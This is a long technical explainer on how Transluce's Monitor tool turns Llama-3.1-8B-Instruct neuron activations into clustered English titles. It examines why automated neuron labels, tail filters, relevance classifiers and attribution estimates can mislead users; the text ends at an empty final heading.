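# How language-model summaries of active neurons can mislead

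## What does an interface that summarizes active neurons show?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained AI model as it computes an answer. A large language model produces many millions of unlabeled internal values during a single reply, so researchers have begun to use a second language model to write short English descriptions of what individual parts of the first one respond to. Some tools also list the parts that were active in a given conversation, group those with similar descriptions, and have a language model write a title for each group. The user can then read these titles instead of the raw numbers.

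Monitor is a tool of this kind, released in October 2024 by the independent research lab Transluce. It works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion parameters that Meta lets anyone download. A user types a prompt, the model replies, and Monitor displays a list of titles such as "legal terms, judicial proceedings", each with a count of the neurons behind it. Whether users can fairly read this list as an account of what the model was thinking about depends on how Monitor turns neuron activations into titles.

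### Neurons, activations and labels

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passes every token through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which processes the information at each position. In this report, a neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It outputs one number per token, called its activation. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so the model has 458,752 in total.

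Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Transluce's account of how it described all of these neurons, give the formula for an activation:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the feed-forward part of the layer, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of the neuron's weights, fixed by training. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. SiLU is the function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Suppose the first product is 2 and the second is −1.5. SiLU turns the 2 into about 1.76, and multiplying that by −1.5 gives an activation of about −2.64. The activation of this type of neuron can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and both extremes may carry meaning.

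The number −2.64 means little by itself. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect exemplars, the excerpts on which the neuron fires unusually strongly. Choi and colleagues collected separate sets of exemplars for each neuron's positive and negative extremes. The two sets are sometimes related. For example, one neuron is most negative on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positive on passages that mention the Eastern Sierra or the east coast.

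A language model then reads the exemplars and writes several candidates for a neuron label, a short description of what the exemplars have in common. A scoring procedure selects the best candidate. One label in Transluce's database begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning". Every neuron gets one label for its positive side and another for its negative side, for a total of 917,504 labels.

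### From activations to a list of neurons

A single conversation involves fewer neurons than that, but still far too many to read. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked the model 54 moral questions through Monitor and saved what the interface displayed. One was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The team capped replies at 600 tokens. A reply of that length produces about 275 million activations (458,752 neurons times 600 tokens), not counting those for the question.

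Monitor has to rank these numbers, and raw activations compare badly across neurons. A value of 3 may be routine for one neuron and unheard of for another. Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme value of the same neuron:

normalized activation = activation / Q

For the positive side, Q is the neuron's 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile, the value it exceeds on only about 1 token in 100,000. For the negative side, Q is the 10⁻⁵ quantile, the value it falls below equally rarely. A score of 1 means the activation equals Q, and a score of 2 means it is twice Q. Dividing a negative activation by a negative Q gives a positive score, so both sides of a neuron share one scale.

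Dasdan and colleagues worked out from Transluce's released code what Monitor does next in its default view. Once the reply is complete, Monitor computes activations over the whole conversation, including the user's question, the model's reply, and the template tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. It keeps an activation only if it lies in the upper or lower 10⁻⁵ tail for that neuron and the matching label is flagged as interesting. For each neuron with any activations left, Monitor displays the token with the highest score. These neurons are called surfaced neurons, and the table has one row for each.

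The table for the trolley question had 56,601 rows, or about one neuron in eight. That is a large share, since a neuron should pass the test on only about 1 token in 50,000, counting both tails. Part of the reason is that a neuron needs to pass on only one token in a conversation of several hundred. Across the 54 questions, the tables ranged from 35,416 to 80,809 rows. Oddly, 38.3% of all rows had a negative score, which happens when an activation and the Q that Monitor divides it by have opposite signs. Dasdan and colleagues excluded those rows from their own analysis, which still left 34,301 rows for the trolley question.

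These tables are why a summary is useful in practice. In their first experiments with the interface, Choi and colleagues observed that even readable labels add up to a large amount of data that people can't use without further processing.

### Activation and attribution

Normalized activation measures how unusual a neuron's activity was, not whether that activity affected the reply. A neuron can reach its highest recorded activation on the word "trolley" without changing the model's recommendation.

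For questions about effects, Monitor offers a different measure, attribution. The user picks a token in the reply, and Monitor computes for each neuron:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the chosen token changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If the preference changed linearly with the activation, setting the activation to zero would change the preference by exactly the activation times the gradient. Real models are not linear, so this product, the attribution, is an estimate. Ablation tests the effect directly by setting neurons to zero, running the model again and observing how the output changes. It takes a separate run for each neuron or group of neurons tested, whereas a single backward pass yields the gradients of all neurons, so an interactive tool relies on the estimate.

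A neuron's activation and attribution can differ widely. In an invented example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.04, while a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.6 has an attribution of −0.3. The second neuron is less active but has more than seven times the estimated effect, and it works against the chosen token. Choi and colleagues encountered similar cases in practice. They mention behaviours that depend on neurons in the lower part of their activation range, and neurons with high attribution whose activations fall outside the top range from which the exemplars came.

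A user who switches from activation to attribution can therefore get a different list of neurons, and different titles, for the same conversation. Dasdan and colleagues used the default view, which ranks neurons by activation, and say they did not measure causal contribution.

### From labels to titles

So far every step has worked with the model's own numbers. The grouping works with the labels. Transluce set out the procedure in its 2024 write-up, *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*. It runs as follows:

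1. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, shortens the label of each neuron.
2. Another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, turns each shortened label into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm puts labels with similar embeddings into the same cluster.
4. GPT-4o mini receives the shortened labels of each cluster, writes a title for them, and rates how similar they are in meaning on a scale from 1 (most similar) to 7.
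5. Monitor displays a cluster only if it contains at least three neurons and has a rating of 3 or lower.

GPT-4o mini therefore summarizes both single labels and whole clusters. The general design is older than Monitor. In a 2023 paper, OpenAI's researchers embedded their neuron explanations for GPT-2, clustered them and asked GPT-4 to label each cluster. Willison quotes the relevant sentence from that paper in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

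The clustering in step 3 compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. The algorithm starts with each label in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It measures the similarity of two clusters by "average linkage", which is the average similarity across all pairs with one label from each cluster. The merging stops at a threshold of 0.6, which determines how broad the clusters become.

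The 0.6 threshold could refer to similarity or distance. Transluce describes average linkage on cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.6, which suggests that two clusters merge only if their average similarity is at least 0.6. Dasdan and colleagues, who take their description of this step from Transluce's write-up, call 0.6 a distance threshold. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so on their reading two clusters can merge with an average similarity of just 0.4.

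Whether the 0.6 threshold is a distance or a similarity can determine whether a title appears. Suppose three neurons have labels about trains, railway stations and buses, with invented similarities of 0.7 for trains and stations, 0.5 for trains and buses, and 0.4 for stations and buses. Trains and stations merge on either reading, and their average similarity to buses is 0.45. If 0.6 is a distance, buses join, the cluster has three neurons, and GPT-4o mini might title it "public transport". If 0.6 is a similarity, buses stay out, the cluster has only two neurons, and Monitor displays nothing.

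Common software for this kind of clustering takes a distance as its cut-off, which supports Dasdan and colleagues' reading, but Monitor may not follow that convention. Only the line of Monitor's code that calls the clustering routine could show which reading is correct, and neither written account includes it.

### The titles for the trolley question

Dasdan and colleagues collected the cluster titles in a separate session, so the titles belong to a different reply to the same question. These were the largest clusters, together with the first one whose title concerned ethics:

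| Position | Cluster title | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | extensive medical, scientific terminology | 172 |
| 2 | trains, transportation systems, railway terminology | 113 |
| 3 | comprehensive mathematical concepts, proofs, LaTeX | 110 |
| 4 | legal terms, judicial proceedings | 89 |
| 5 | comprehensive biblical references, divine themes | 82 |
| 8 | philosophical concepts, ethics, philosophers, theories | 77 |

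A cluster about physical and medical restraint and bondage ranked 40th. The question describes five people who are "tied up". When the team asked the same question again with only the spacing changed, the railway cluster came first, with 137 neurons.

The list is sorted by the number of neurons in each cluster, which appears beside the cluster's title. This number doesn't measure how strongly the neurons fired, and a high position doesn't mean that the model dealt with that subject early. Monitor produced between 286 and 755 clusters per question, with an average of 575, so the first screen shows only a small part of the summary. The clusters also include far fewer neurons than the table does. Their counts for this question add up to 5,848, while the table has tens of thousands of rows.

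One reader, commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter that announced the lab, described asking Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". The model answered zero. Monitor displayed clusters about currency and Indian cities, which the reader connected with "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. The reader then steered the model, which means setting chosen neurons to values other than their natural ones. Llama gave the correct answer, two, when the currency and city neurons were suppressed. This is one person's report of one question, but Monitor's design encourages the same steps of reading a title, guessing the cause of an error, and intervening on the neurons under that title.

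Transluce calls the component that produces the clusters an "AI linter", after the programs that scan source code for likely mistakes. Choi and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that it sometimes fails to show informative clusters, and suggested that user feedback could guide it.

### Whether Monitor is still available

Transluce (2024) published Monitor's code about a week after the launch under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. In August 2026 the repository was still public and not marked as archived, and its last update was listed as March 16, 2026. Running a private copy requires access keys from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as permission to download Llama from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

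The state of the hosted, browser-based version is less certain. Dasdan and colleagues collected their data from it with scripts that operated the web page. The service was unstable under that load, so they needed several attempts to get usable data and had to drop a plan to collect more than one reply per question. Their study is good evidence that the hosted version stayed online after its launch period, but weaker evidence that it is available in any given week of late 2026. Transluce has also released a newer library, ADAG, which traces how neurons affect one another and the output.

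### Where error can enter

The title "trains, transportation systems, railway terminology" summarizes 113 neurons. It accurately describes the model's activity only if four separate conditions hold.

- The labels have to be correct. Each of the 113 neurons must respond to what its label describes, in this conversation as well as in the exemplars from which a language model wrote the label.
- The filters have to let the right neurons through. Monitor can group only the neurons that reach an extreme activation and carry a label with the "interesting" flag, and it displays only the clusters that meet the limits on size and similarity.
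- The grouping has to bring together neurons that belong together. Monitor judges this by the wording of the labels, so 113 neurons can share a cluster without doing the same job in the model.
- The title has to fit the labels. GPT-4o mini writes a handful of words to cover all 113, and no later step in Monitor compares those words with the activations of the neurons.

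## How reliable are the labels on single neurons?

The title "trains, transportation systems, railway terminology" covers 113 labels, which a language model wrote long before anyone asked the trolley question. Dasdan and colleagues collected the title but did not verify individual labels on their moral questions. Whether readers can rely on such labels depends on how Transluce made them and how well they have done in other researchers' tests.

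### How Transluce made the labels

Choi and colleagues took their text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They cut it into excerpts of up to 95 tokens and divided these into three equal parts, one for writing labels, one for choosing among them and one for testing. For each side of each neuron, the procedure is:

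1. Llama processes the first part of the text. The excerpts with the most extreme activations become the neuron's exemplars.
2. A language model called the explainer reads 10 to 20 exemplars, in which double braces mark the most active tokens, and proposes a label. Repeating this yields 25 candidates.
3. A second model, the simulator, receives a candidate label and 25 excerpts from the second part of the text. For each token, it predicts the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
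4. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the candidate's simulation score. The candidate with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

The explainer is a version of GPT-4o mini that Choi and colleagues trained further on high-scoring labels. The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model under study, further trained to predict activations. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

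One neuron in layer 31 shows why the scoring is useful. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about dark matter. These texts share no subject, but each contains a word with the letters "ab" or their Russian equivalent ("ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito"). A candidate that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A candidate about stability, reliability and quality scored only 0.08, although it sounded more natural and a person skimming the candidates might well have picked it.

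### What a score of 0.61 leaves unexplained

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the winning labels had an average simulation score of 0.61 on the third part of the text, which was not used to write or choose them. The score is a correlation, so 1 would mean that the predicted and real activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the real activations that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. For a neuron with a score of 0.61, that share is about 37%, which leaves 63% unexplained. Even the label about reinforcement learning, with a score of 0.83, leaves about 31% unexplained.

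The simulator may be responsible for part of this gap. Choi and colleagues scored the same labels again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that was given instructions for the task but no special training. The average fell to 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. It is hard to know which score is closer to the one a human reader would get using the labels. The larger model is probably worse at the task itself. Choi and colleagues warn that the specially trained model may have learned links between labels and activations that no person would see, so labels that people would learn little from may still score high.

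Average scores also vary by layer, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, scores cluster around two values, so these layers seem to contain one group of neurons that the labels describe fairly well and another that they describe poorly.

### Labels fitted only to the strongest activations

Each score is based on 25 excerpts, the 20 on which the neuron is most active and 5 chosen at random from the text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* why such a test can miss a bad label. For example, a label might say that a neuron fires on the years 2000 and 2001 when it fires only on "2000". Only an excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of finding one among the five random excerpts is about 0.5%. The label can therefore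 get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

Huang and colleagues tested labels that OpenAI had produced by having GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers, and they placed each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

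Even among the labels that scored highest on OpenAI's own measure, the neurons fired on only 64% of the strings their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Accuracy in this test had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label. This is limited evidence against the score, because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is harder to detect in such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors involve weak activity that an interface like Monitor would never display. But their argument about rare errors also applies to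 Transluce's scores, which use just five random excerpts as well.

Checking labels by eye has a similar weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that comparing a label with a neuron's top excerpts measures only recall, which is how much of the strongest activity the label covers. It doesn't test whether the label fits the neuron's lower activations, or whether everything the label covers makes the neuron fire.

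 *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore compares labels with activations across all inputs, strong and weak.

In 100 million tokens of text, a neuron passes Monitor's threshold Q about 1,000 times on each side, but the explainer reads only 10 to 20 excerpts from the very top of the range. Even activity high enough to pass Monitor's filter can therefore be at a level that wasn't used to write the neuron's label.

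In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of Transluce's own labels. They picked 1,000 neurons at random from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o mini rate whether excerpts from a different body of text contained the concept in the label. One of their measures, purity, is close to 1 if a neuron activates strongly only on excerpts that contain the concept, and close to 0 if other excerpts also activate it strongly. Many labels had low purity despite high simulation scores. Purity was worse among the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores than in the whole sample.

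Puri and colleagues suspect the cause is how Transluce trained its explainer, which learned from labels with high simulation scores. They used a simpler method to write their own labels for the same neurons and got much higher purity. They tested one layer and used another language model for the rating, but the labels they tested are the same ones Monitor displays.

### Neurons that respond to several things

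Low purity often means that a neuron is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things, and a single label describes only one of them. Researchers described how misleading this can be two years before OpenAI published its GPT-4 labels. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in this list as a unit and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. (These units are outputs of a whole layer, not neurons in a feed-forward part, but the method of reading them is the same.)

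The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were statements that began with a date, such as one about an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of somewhere. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the unit, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

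Unit 221 was typical. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top sentences and which were random. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, a unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers also produced patterns in 82% of cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. A theme shared by a unit's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

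Transluce reduced this risk by mixing chats with web pages, but it still gives each side of a neuron one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes using several labels. Its method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has a language model label each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning responded to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences and opinions, and to "a" or "an" before certain nouns. *NeuronScope* (2026) also counts the distinct concepts that single neurons respond to, including neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

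Keeping the best of several candidate labels makes even wrong labels look better than chance, as a control experiment with PRISM showed. The experiment measured how often text written to fit a label activated the neuron more than other text did, where 0.5 is chance. The best of a neuron's five labels reached 0.85, but when the researchers replaced the labels with ones from other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. Transluce picks from 25 candidates, but its scores on fresh text differ by only 0.04 on average from the scores used to choose the labels.

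### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Other labels identify roughly the right topic but cover the wrong range of inputs. Puri and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but was labeled just "belt". The label fits the exemplars, since they all contain the word, but sentences about leather belts would not activate the unit. Huang and colleagues found that a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but did not fire on "magenta".

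A label can also be too narrow. For example, a hypothetical neuron that fires on all scheduled transport could be labeled "trains" if its 20 strongest excerpts all came from railway timetables. In a conversation about ferries, that neuron would then add one to the count of a railway cluster.

Labels are often worded too vaguely to tell exactly what they cover. More than 30% of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They also mention a label for punctuation at the end of sentences, "specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Readers can't ask for clarification as they could in a conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

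### Labels that describe the input when the effect matters

The tests so far concern what makes a neuron fire. A user who wants to know why Llama gave a certain answer needs to know what the neuron does once it fires, and a label written from exemplars contains no direct information about that.

Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels on tasks such as converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming a country's capital. They ran the model on one sentence, but gave selected neurons the activations they have on another sentence of the same form. If those neurons carry the country, for example, a model that reads a sentence about Canada with activations from one about France should answer "Paris". The team selected neurons by their labels, at random, or by measuring directly which ones fire on the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons selected by label changed the answer about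 as often as random ones. Labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance, but far worse than direct measurement. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels separately for inputs and effects on 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to its label and five that should not. Transluce's labels passed 89.8% of the time, the highest rate of any method compared, while a label unrelated to its neuron would pass about half the time.

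For the effect test, the team steered the neuron to high values while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random neurons, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Transluce's labels did worse than two methods that ignore exemplars. One uses the model's weights to identify which tokens a neuron makes more likely, and the other raises the neuron's activation and records which tokens become more likely. No method did very well on units in feed-forward layers, where success rates reached only about 45 to 50%. Steering to extreme values is also crude, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy.

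Their opening example shows how the two kinds of description can differ. One unit fires on text about competition in business and finance, and it pushes the model towards words about war. Neither description alone explains the unit, which seems to help produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The team also compared both kinds of description for 100 units of another model, Gemma 2. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the effect-based description was more general or added a different aspect.

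*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) derives descriptions of features entirely from a model's weights. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. In two Gemma 2 models, only 24% and 26% of features were tied to a coherent group of output tokens. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing one of these features changed the model's preference for the feature's main token more than removing a comparable feature did. Liu and Deng also found features that steer the next layer's attention, a function that no list of topics would describe.

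The 24% and 26% figures depend heavily on Liu and Deng's thresholds, and features of this kind tend to be easier to interpret than raw neurons. The work is therefore indirect evidence about Monitor. It still gives a reason to expect that some neurons have no topic, even though Transluce's procedure labels every neuron.

### Causes further back in the text

An explainer sees which tokens a neuron fired on, but the reason it fired may lie earlier in the text. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "sentence" only if the text began with a criminal trial. The exemplars highlight "sentence", so the explainer may write a label about grammar. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Transluce's newer library, uses the term "locality bias" for the assumption that a neuron's immediate surroundings are enough to describe it.

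They tested the assumption on 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they took the 20 strongest exemplars from 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. They then used gradients to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The 8 preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers, and less and less well in later layers.

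A neuron can also affect predictions later in the text. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the earliest layer, that neuron was active at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

These are estimates from a small body of text, and documents of 128 tokens can't show dependence on anything further back. Transluce's explainer reads whole excerpts, so it can pick up some of the context. But its excerpts have at most 95 tokens, 30 of which are a standard chat opening, while a Monitor conversation can run to several hundred. This method can't show that a neuron is responding to something in the user's question 400 tokens earlier.

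### How the labels compare with a human expert's

Choi and colleagues can defend the labels by pointing out that people do no better. Four experts tried the task, and the one with the most consistently high scores, a member of the team, labelled the 100 test neurons in six hours. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could revise each label after seeing its simulation score. The expert's labels averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61, with the automated label scoring higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. With the larger simulator that had no special training, the expert's labels averaged 0.34 and the automated ones 0.38, and the automated label scored higher on 65 neurons.

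The expert and the explainer also tended to struggle with the same neurons, which suggests that much of the unexplained variation comes from neurons that no short phrase describes well. This overlap and the pass rate of almost 90% in the input test are good evidence that most labels carry real information about what activates a neuron.

However, the comparison can't detect errors that the expert and the explainer share. Both worked from the strongest exemplars, and the same simulators scored both sets of labels. If the exemplars don't show a neuron's other meanings or its effect on the output, the expert's label will miss them too. For their moral questions, Dasdan and colleagues therefore use the labels to sort the activity they measured, and do not take a label about ethics as proof that the neuron performs moral reasoning.

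## Which neurons do the filters remove?

When Monitor turns activations into titles, it drops neurons that never reach an extreme activation and neurons whose labels a classifier marks as uninteresting, and it keeps only one token for each remaining neuron. A neuron dropped before the grouping can't contribute to a title, even if its label is accurate. These steps shorten the output, but they also change which kinds of neurons a user reads about.

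### The extreme-tail rule

The tail rule compares each neuron only with its own usual activity. Suppose neuron A has a Q of 3 and outputs about 0.9 on every token of a reply. Its score stays at 0.3, so Monitor leaves it out. Neuron B has a Q of 2 and stays near zero except on one word, where it jumps to 2.1. Its score there is 1.05, so Monitor gives it a row. If neuron A makes every sentence of the reply slightly more cautious, no title will reflect that.

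The rule is reasonable because a neuron that is moderately active in every conversation can't explain what sets this one apart, and a user who wants to know why Llama gave an odd answer has reason to start with unusual activity. However, Choi and colleagues found some behaviours that depend on neurons in the lower part of their range. No published study seems to have measured how much of Llama's output depends on neurons below the threshold, so the size of this bias is unknown.

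The rule will probably miss most activity in which w₁ · z is negative. A neuron's activation is SiLU(w₁ · z) multiplied by w₂ · z, and each dot product can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who built the tool *GLUScope* to analyze such neurons, point out that the four possible sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. If both dot products are 3, the activation is about 8.6. If both are −3, the activation is also positive but only about 0.4, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Activations with a negative w₁ · z will therefore rarely reach a neuron's extreme tail. This follows from the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have checked it on Monitor's data.

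The hosted version of Monitor may have applied a looser threshold than the one in the published code. Any activation that passes Q should have a score of at least 1, but Dasdan and colleagues report average scores of about 0.8 per question, even after they removed the negative ones. The table for the trolley question also had 56,601 rows, whereas at most about 6,400 neurons would pass the threshold over 700 tokens of ordinary text. Unusual text could explain some of the extra rows, but not the scores below 1. Dasdan and colleagues did not verify that the hosted version followed the published code. A looser threshold would let in more moderately active neurons, although they would still rank near the bottom of the table.

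### The relevance classifier

Monitor also filters neurons by the wording of their labels. Transluce trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labeled examples to decide which labels are interesting enough to display. The classifier removes labels it classifies as about syntax, too vague or too polysemantic. The database contains roughly 900 labels for every training example.

Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid. At two seconds per row, a user would need more than 31 hours to read the trolley table, even after the classifier has run. A label about commas or the word "the" would fit nearly any conversation, so displaying it would rarely help.

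A neuron with a dull label can still matter. The layer 31 neuron that responds to the letters "ab" is accurately labeled with a list of word fragments, and a filter against syntax could easily remove it. This would hardly matter for a question about ethics, but for a question about spelling, neurons that respond to letters are among the first a researcher would want to examine.

The "berry" question from the reader comment on Transluce's founders' letter is about spelling. If the classifier had removed neurons with labels about letters, the reader would have seen fewer alternatives to the explanation about rupees, whatever caused the error. Suppressing the currency and city neurons did correct the answer, which is some evidence for that explanation. But the commenter doesn't mention suppressing other neurons for comparison, and users have no reason to try neurons they never see.

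Monitor's filter against polysemantic labels can also remove a neuron with a more complete label and keep one with a misleading label. Suppose two neurons both respond to recipes, tax law and Dutch surnames. The explainer lists all three subjects for one neuron, and the classifier rejects the label as too polysemantic. The other neuron's exemplars happen to be mostly about tax, so the explainer labels it "tax law" and the classifier keeps it. Puri and colleagues found many labels with low purity in layer 19, so neurons like the second one are probably common, but no study seems to have measured how often this happens.

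The classifier also misses some labels it should remove. Dasdan and colleagues found labels about formatting or tokenization among the highest-scoring rows in every set of questions they tried. Users therefore can't assume that all the labels they see are meaningful or that only trivial ones were removed.

### One row per neuron, for question and answer together

Monitor shows each neuron once, at its strongest token in the whole conversation, so a neuron that reaches its extreme on one word gets the same row as a neuron that stays there for a hundred words. The table also gives each neuron only one label, even if both of its sides were active. In a conversation about Portland and the Eastern Sierra, the neuron with one label for each region would appear only under the label with the higher score.

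The rows that Dasdan and colleagues exported don't include the token either, so they couldn't tell whether a neuron had peaked on the question or on the answer. This matters because Llama writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Suppose a reply opens with "I would pull the lever" and mentions utilitarianism 200 tokens later. If a neuron peaks on "utilitarianism", that activation can't have contributed to the opening, which was already written. But Monitor can put this neuron in the same cluster as one that peaked on the question. A user who reads the cluster's title, "philosophical concepts, ethics, philosophers, theories", may conclude that Llama considered ethical theory before it decided, when the theory only appeared in the justification.

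Replies also tend to be longer than questions. If a question had 100 tokens and the reply had 600, and peaks were spread evenly across them, about 86% of the rows would come from Llama's reply. Real peaks aren't spread evenly, and the true share is unknown.

Dasdan and colleagues raise this problem for their own results. Neurons with ethics labels ranked high on trolley questions that contain almost no moral vocabulary, possibly because of the moral vocabulary in Llama's answers. They add that activity during the answer is not necessarily an artifact, because each word Llama writes becomes part of its input, so a neuron that is active early in a reply can influence the rest. They propose measuring activity on the question's tokens before Llama writes anything, and then separately on the tokens of its reply.

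### Surfaced neurons without a title

Most neurons in the table never reach a cluster. Every table had at least 35,416 rows, but the neuron counts beside the cluster titles added up to only 2,189 to 7,130 per question. For the trolley question, the clusters contained about 10% as many neurons as the table had rows, or 17% if negative scores are left out. The tables and clusters came from different replies, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the highest cluster total is about a fifth of the lowest row count. If clusters overlap, the totals could count a neuron twice, which would make the actual gap larger.

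Dasdan and colleagues could not determine which neurons were missing because the export does not list the members of each cluster. Monitor's procedure suggests some possibilities. A cluster needs at least three neurons, so the procedure drops any neuron whose label resembles no other label, however active the neuron was. It also drops neurons if GPT-4o mini rates their cluster as too mixed. The hosted version may also have applied the strict tail threshold to the clusters but not to the table. That threshold would pass roughly 6,400 neurons in 700 tokens of ordinary text, which is within the range of the cluster totals.

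If the missing neurons were only moderately active, the titles still cover most of the unusual activity. If they were highly active but had unusual labels, the titles are skewed toward themes that many neurons share, and may leave out a single neuron with a specific and relevant label. A list of the neurons in each cluster would help readers tell which explanation is right.

### Selecting neurons by attribution

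Attribution avoids some of these biases. The user chooses a token in the reply, and activity after that token has a gradient of zero because it can't affect earlier text. Attribution can also select neurons with steady activation. If neuron A, with its constant activation of 0.9, has a gradient of 0.5 for a cautious word, its attribution is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Neuron B's attribution is zero if it had no effect on that word, even if its activation was far more unusual.

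The result depends heavily on the chosen token. A user who picks "lever" in "I would pull the lever" learns which neurons pushed the model toward the word "lever" at that position, and these may not be the neurons that pushed it toward choosing to pull the lever.

Attribution and ablation can also disagree about which neuron matters more. In this invented example, the model's preference for a token depends on one neuron's activation, a, in two different ways:

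| | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the token | 12a / (1 + a) | a² |
| Activation | 3 | 2 |
| Preference at that activation | 9 | 4 |
| Preference after ablation | 0 | 0 |
| **Real effect** | **9** | **4** |
| Gradient | 0.75 | 4 |
| **Attribution** | **2.25** | **8** |

As neuron C's activation increases, the preference rises quickly at first and then levels off. At an activation of 3 the curve is fairly flat, so the gradient is small and attribution is only a quarter of the real effect. Neuron D's curve is steepest at its current activation, so attribution is twice the real effect. A user who ranks by attribution would put D first, although ablating C changes the preference more than twice as much as ablating D.

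Both errors occur in real models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the underestimate on a flat stretch of the curve as a known failure of gradient methods. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) traces an overestimate for one connection in a model to a curve that starts steep and flattens as the activation moves away from its original value.

### How large the gap is in practice

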